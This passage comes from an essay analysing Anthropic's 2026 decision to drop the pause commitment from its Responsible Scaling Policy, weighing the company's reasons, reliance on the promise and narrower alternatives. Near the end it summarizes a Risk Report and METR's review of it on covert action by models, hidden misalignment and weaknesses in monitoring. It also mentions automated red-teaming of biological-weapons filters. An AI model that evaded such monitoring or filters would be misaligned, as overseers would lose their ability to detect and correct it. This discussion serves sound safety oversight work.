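| How dangerous it must be | Likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help to prevent | A serious risk to the world, from a model at or near a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Why Anthropic could loosen its rules | To help defend against that actor | Because its own models would add little to the risk |
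| What Anthropic would do in return | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

The wider exception reversed the principle in the 2023 footnote, because Anthropic could now justify its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's. Anthropic listed 11 changes in its changelog for version 2.0 but did not mention this one, and it told readers that it was "maintaining our commitment". Anthropic had therefore made its promise depend on its rivals' actions 16 months before dropping it.

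Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define its tests for ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It withdrew that promise in March 2025 as an unnecessary complication, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards two months later. It never fully defined the higher levels, so by 2026 it was promising to pause until it met standards that it had not finished writing.

### How firm the promise was

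Karnofsky helped develop the idea of RSPs in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted RSPs to push companies to work faster on safeguards, to try out practices that legislators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks these goals didn't need an unbreakable promise, because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of its own standard. He points out that he discussed escape clauses in his earlier writing on if-then commitments and presented policy action as the aim, but he accepts that the first RSP gave a different impression.

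More than a dozen times, Anthropic employees told the critic Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the RSP bound the company. Some also told him that Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reproduces a written exchange that supports Habryka's account. A sceptic had complained that the RSP left it unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the document. Hubinger now says he meant only that the text stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answers that a company has not made a commitment if it can change the conditions whenever it likes.

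Karnofsky explains why he wanted companies to make such promises, while Habryka describes what Anthropic promised. Both accounts can be true, since a firm promise can be a way of influencing legislators. Habryka says that Karnofsky's comments to him were reasonable and consistent, unlike those of other staff. What Anthropic owed depends more on the text and how the company described it than on the designers' hopes.

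On that basis, the 2023 promise was firm, with a narrow exception and a power to amend. After October 2024 it was conditional, but employees who kept describing it as binding helped hide the condition. The promise also guarded against permanent harm, because nobody can recall a stolen model. Anthropic therefore needed a strong reason to weaken it.

### What changed in version 3.0

| | What Anthropic did |
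| --- | --- |
| Kept | Its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters on requests and answers, access controls and security measures. It promised to maintain or improve them |
| Dropped | The promise to pause, and the ladder of ever-stricter safety levels |
| Moved to recommendations for the whole industry | Security strong enough to resist theft by states, and a "strong argument" that AI able to automate research won't cause a catastrophe |
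| Added | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals |

A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released, plus internal models that could pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must estimate the overall danger in the report and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It must also say when it considers a model dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are equally dangerous. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, rather than hard commitments.

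Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, noticed a smaller change that later became more important. Anthropic had listed cyber operations in the RSP as a capability to watch, then removed them without explanation.

### Testing the reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement: ambiguous evidence about what models could do, slow government action, and safeguards that one company could not build alone. Karnofsky added that the old thresholds had discouraged honest assessment.

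Anthropic had expected it to be clear when a model crossed a capability threshold, but it found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available.

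These are real discoveries about testing, but they did not make the promise unworkable. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The company did this in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that the model required them. Anthropic had hoped to use a crossed threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. That hope failed, which was a good reason to find another way of persuading them.

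Slow government action showed that a belief behind the old commitment was wrong, and the Canadian court considered the same kind of fact in *Carter*. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help with the most demanding safeguards by the time models needed them. In 2023 the British government was preparing an AI safety summit and the White House was preparing an executive order. By 2026 the US government was putting competitiveness first. Governments had made some progress, including the laws that drew on frameworks like the RSP, but Karnofsky replies that no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. A commenter pointed out that the EU's Code of Practice already calls for companies to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, although each company makes that judgement itself.

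The timing is harder to defend. Karnofsky says the disappointment over regulation was not new by February 2026, and that he had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 in the meantime, each with the promise in its opening lines. A large company can reasonably take a year to decide, but Anthropic could have told readers that the promise was under review.

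Anthropic cited the research institute RAND to show that some safeguards were out of reach. RAND judged its highest level of security, SL5, "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate the next security standard in the old RSP with SL4, one level lower, so RAND's judgement about SL5 doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed to reach SL4. Karnofsky's argument is better. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well need protection from state-backed attackers within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide it in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the business almost as severely.

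The difficulty of building the safeguards makes the promise to pause very expensive, but a company can always keep such a promise. Anthropic wrote the commitment for the case in which its safeguards were not ready, and it had promised to plan its finances for that case. The difficulty is therefore not enough by itself to justify removing the commitment. Anthropic also needed to show that pausing while other developers continued would do more harm than good.

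The complaint about incentives is the strongest of the four. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to enormous costs or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to keep finding that its models had not. Karnofsky, who spent much of his time implementing the policy, thought it was damaging the company's risk assessment. A rule that discourages people from measuring a danger honestly weakens every safeguard that depends on the measurement. Anthropic could hardly have learned how serious this problem was without trying the rule.

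Even so, Anthropic could have dealt with this incentive by letting someone with no stake in the answer decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 leaves some of that incentive in place. Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable", and if it decides that one is, it must seek outside review and take account of competitors' safeguards.

### Revising before the problem arises

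Anthropic's central argument is that pausing alone, while rivals went ahead with weak protections, could make the world less safe. Anthropic admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but says it looks likely enough to prepare for. It kept that admission in version 3.4, in July 2026.

The U.S. Supreme Court decides only actual disputes, so it cannot overrule a precedent just because it expects the precedent to cause trouble. A developer can revise a commitment earlier, and there are good reasons to let it. If Anthropic had waited until a finished model was ready for release, people would have suspected it of changing the rule for that model, and anyone who relied on the promise would have had no time to adjust. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its word, still prefers that it announced the change in advance. Karnofsky adds that the old rule was already doing harm,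 because staff had to choose between preparing for standards they thought unreachable and doing work that would reduce risk sooner.

The weakness of revising a commitment early is that the company's reason is still a forecast, and the company benefits if people believe it. Karnofsky expects a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He may be right, but nobody had tested this by February 2026. A promise to pause also has most of its value before a pause is required, because it pushes the company to finish its safeguards in time. Anthropic gave up that pressure immediately to avoid a dilemma it might never have faced.

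A developer can announce a revision before putting it into effect. Anthropic could have published version 3.0 in February and kept the old promise in force until its board found, with evidence outsiders could check, that a competitor was about to reach a threshold without comparable safeguards. Karnofsky considered holding the new policy back until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He wrote that this would not obviously have been wrong, but he leaned against it.

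### Who had relied on the promise

Critics wrote that many people had relied on the pause commitment, including when they chose their careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. He could not recall seeing such a case.

The public evidence partly supports him. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says that Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 on different grounds, telling him the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. By his account, the RSP became the argument for Anthropic's safety only after the company had abandoned that position. But someone who was reassured has not necessarily lost anything. Habryka estimates that people in AI safety moved around 60% of their talent and money into plans built on if-then commitments, such as organisations whose tests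 would show when a model had become dangerous. A METR employee objected that the group had not taken many people away from technical safety work. Much of the testing is also useful without a pause commitment, so only part of that investment would count as a loss.

People who stopped opposing Anthropic have a better claim. According to Mowshowitz, many of those who feared AI saw RSPs as a compromise that let companies keep building as long as they would stop when their safeguards fell behind. Anyone who accepted that bargain can't recover the time they could have spent campaigning for a law.

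Nobody has collected the specifics that Karnofsky asked for, and Anthropic was best placed to do so. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company had recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asked those recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He did not mention the pause commitment. But Anthropic had called it perhaps the most notable part of the RSP, so it should have expected some recruits to care about the commitment, and it could have asked its staff how many did.

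Anthropic's announcement does not discuss anyone who had relied on the promise. A US agency that ignored such reliance when reversing a policy could lose in court, as the government did in the *Regents* case. If Anthropic had looked and found that few people had changed their plans because of the promise, it would have had evidence to answer its critics.

### Narrower changes that were available

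Williams and Freund compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause when necessary, or dropped it openly and added other measures. They prefer the third. But Anthropic could also have narrowed or repaired the promise.

| Alternative | What it would have preserved | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the promise and pause when it fell due | The whole commitment | Anthropic believed it would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models |
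| Keep the promise and use the escape clause if necessary | The pause as the normal rule | Anthropic would be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk |
| Publish version 3.0 but delay its effect | The pause until a rival forced the issue | Staff would have to work towards two sets of goals |
| Add Risk Reports and a Roadmap but keep the promise | The whole commitment, with more public information | Karnofsky thought the Roadmap's achievable goals were incompatible with the old requirements |
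| Let an outside body judge the thresholds | The pause, with less incentive to misjudge | Few organisations were qualified to do it |
| Keep the promise only for safeguards already in place | A firm rule on chemical and biological weapons | It would not cover theft by states |

Using the escape clause was the simplest alternative, because Anthropic had already written it. The company would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and lobby for regulation, when a specific competitor's conduct could be examined. Anthropic would also have been tempted to understate its own share of the risk, which is a serious drawback. But version 3.0 also lets Anthropic argue that its share is small, if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve, and the company could have added that approval requirement to the old clause.

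A promise limited to existing safeguards would have been even less burdensome. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that it will maintain its ASL-3 protections, but as Williams and Freund observe, it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not. It could have promised to hold back new models if those protections failed. None of its four reasons is an argument against this promise, since the safeguards exist, Anthropic says their cost was reasonable, and it intends to keep them whatever its competitors do.

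Williams and Freund also suggest setting minimum spending or staffing levels for the Roadmap's goals and requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. They think both measures would have placed a fairly small burden on Anthropic. Anthropic could have offered them as partial compensation for what it removed.

### What defenders and critics concluded

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wants the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but not because it once made a promise that he thinks it should never have made. He still thinks people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic "importantly broke promises", thanks it for admitting this, and concludes that it now offers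 only "statements of intent". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, said he did not feel betrayed because he had never believed in the RSP.

Among the defenders, the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argued that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement. He thinks there is no longer hope of one and that "racing is the right move" in 2026. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed about voluntary slowdowns but not about racing. He said the company had misjudged how policy would develop, which he called sad, and that its new commitments still had "some heft".

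Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they grew more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, and that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic and its competitors behave. This is a sensible view of a company that has already decided not to pause, but it is less helpful for judging that decision, because Anthropic could choose whether to follow the commitment.

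The decision rule helps explain why well-informed people disagree. Using invented numbers, suppose the benefit of dropping the promise is 1 if Anthropic is right that keeping it would do more harm than good. Suppose also that the harm from disrupted reliance, lost credibility and the response of other developers totals 0.2. The confidence Anthropic needs then depends on how much damage dropping the promise would do if Anthropic is wrong.

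| Damage if Anthropic is wrong | Confidence needed to drop the promise |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 36% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 93% |

The rows near the top of the table represent the view that Anthropic would never have paused, or that its pausing would have changed little. People who think a pause at the right moment could prevent a catastrophe should use the bottom row, and they could reject the revision even if they think Anthropic's argument is probably correct. Doubling the harm assigned to lost trust and reliance, to 0.4, would raise the requirement in that row by only about two percentage points, so the dispute over broken promises matters little to their decision.

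### What has happened since

In April 2026, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause, and in version 3.2 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews. In version 3.3, in May, it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and in version 3.4 it revised its threshold for automated research.

Such changes can be hard to judge. With the weapons threshold, a model could cross either the February version or the July version without crossing the other. The February version covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and it concerned weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The July version seems to demand more of the model, which must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but it includes weapons that are only comparable to COVID-19.

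Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company met a Roadmap goal it had set for January 2027. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters and judged the system against outsiders paid to look for such flaws. This supports Karnofsky's claim that achievable goals can motivate staff without the threat of a pause. However, Anthropic chose the goal, had moderate confidence from the start that it would succeed, and graded the result itself.

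Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably limit the harm. In October, METR examined this argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the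 company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is the best evidence in favour of version 3.0, because the public learned something unwelcome that Anthropic's own report had not made clear. But it also shows that version 3.0 lacks a requirement that such a review could test. Under the old RSP, once a model crossed the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic would have had to make the case that it had reduced such risks to acceptable levels, and a review like METR's would have been evidence about whether it had met that requirement. Now the company can continue whatever the review finds. METR's main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable.

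In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The consequences depend on which part it activated. For example, if Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model.

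Then, on 30 November, Anthropic said it would hold back its newest model for six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen protections against hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in general releases so that safety measures could keep up. Hacking, the danger that prompted the delay, was one Anthropic had removed from the RSP nine months earlier.

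The delay supports Karnofsky's side of the argument, since a company with no duty to pause chose to hold back a product while competitors were free to continue. It also weakens the claim that acting alone is pointless. But Anthropic delayed only a release, whereas its old promise also covered training, and the company alone will decide when its progress is satisfactory. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Six weeks is probably too short to meet that condition, though a long extension might meet it.

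Anthropic has also begun to answer Williams and Freund's criticism that, if competition is the real obstacle, the company should push harder for regulation. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law to require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, and to limit how fast developers could advance. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. If it formalises them, it will be making new commitments about the pace of its work less than a year after withdrawing its pause commitment.

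### Findings

Anthropic had good reason to revise the pause commitment and deserves credit for saying so openly. But it did not show that it had to remove the whole promise, or remove it before competitors had created the situation it feared. A narrower promise, with an outside judge for the thresholds, would have addressed Anthropic's best argument and kept more of the protection.

| Step | Finding | Fact on which the finding turns |
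| --- | --- | --- |
| Establish the promise | Firm in 2023, conditional on rivals from October 2024 | Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote and left it out of the changelog |
| Decide how strong a reason is needed | A strong one | The promise guarded against permanent harm, such as the theft of a dangerous model |
| Test for changed facts | Partly met | By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" |
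| Test whether the promise could be carried out | It could, at great cost | Anthropic had agreed to treat an unclear test result as a crossed threshold |
| Weigh reliance | Probably real, but poorly documented | Amodei says many recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and Anthropic published no count of those who relied on this one |
| Estimate the effect on trust | Some specialists lost trust, and nobody has measured how many | Habryka says employees had told him the RSP was binding |
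| Estimate the effect on other developers | No general retreat so far | Weakenings made up a smaller share of other companies' changes in 2026 than in earlier revisions |
| Check the explanation and schedule | Open about the main change, poor on details and notice | 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading, and the policy took effect on the day of publication |
| Look for a narrower change | Several were available | Anthropic did not promise to pause even if its existing safeguards failed |
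| Judge the replacement | More information for the public, fewer obligations for Anthropic | METR found the company's case inadequate for ruling out misalignment, and the policy attached no consequence to that |
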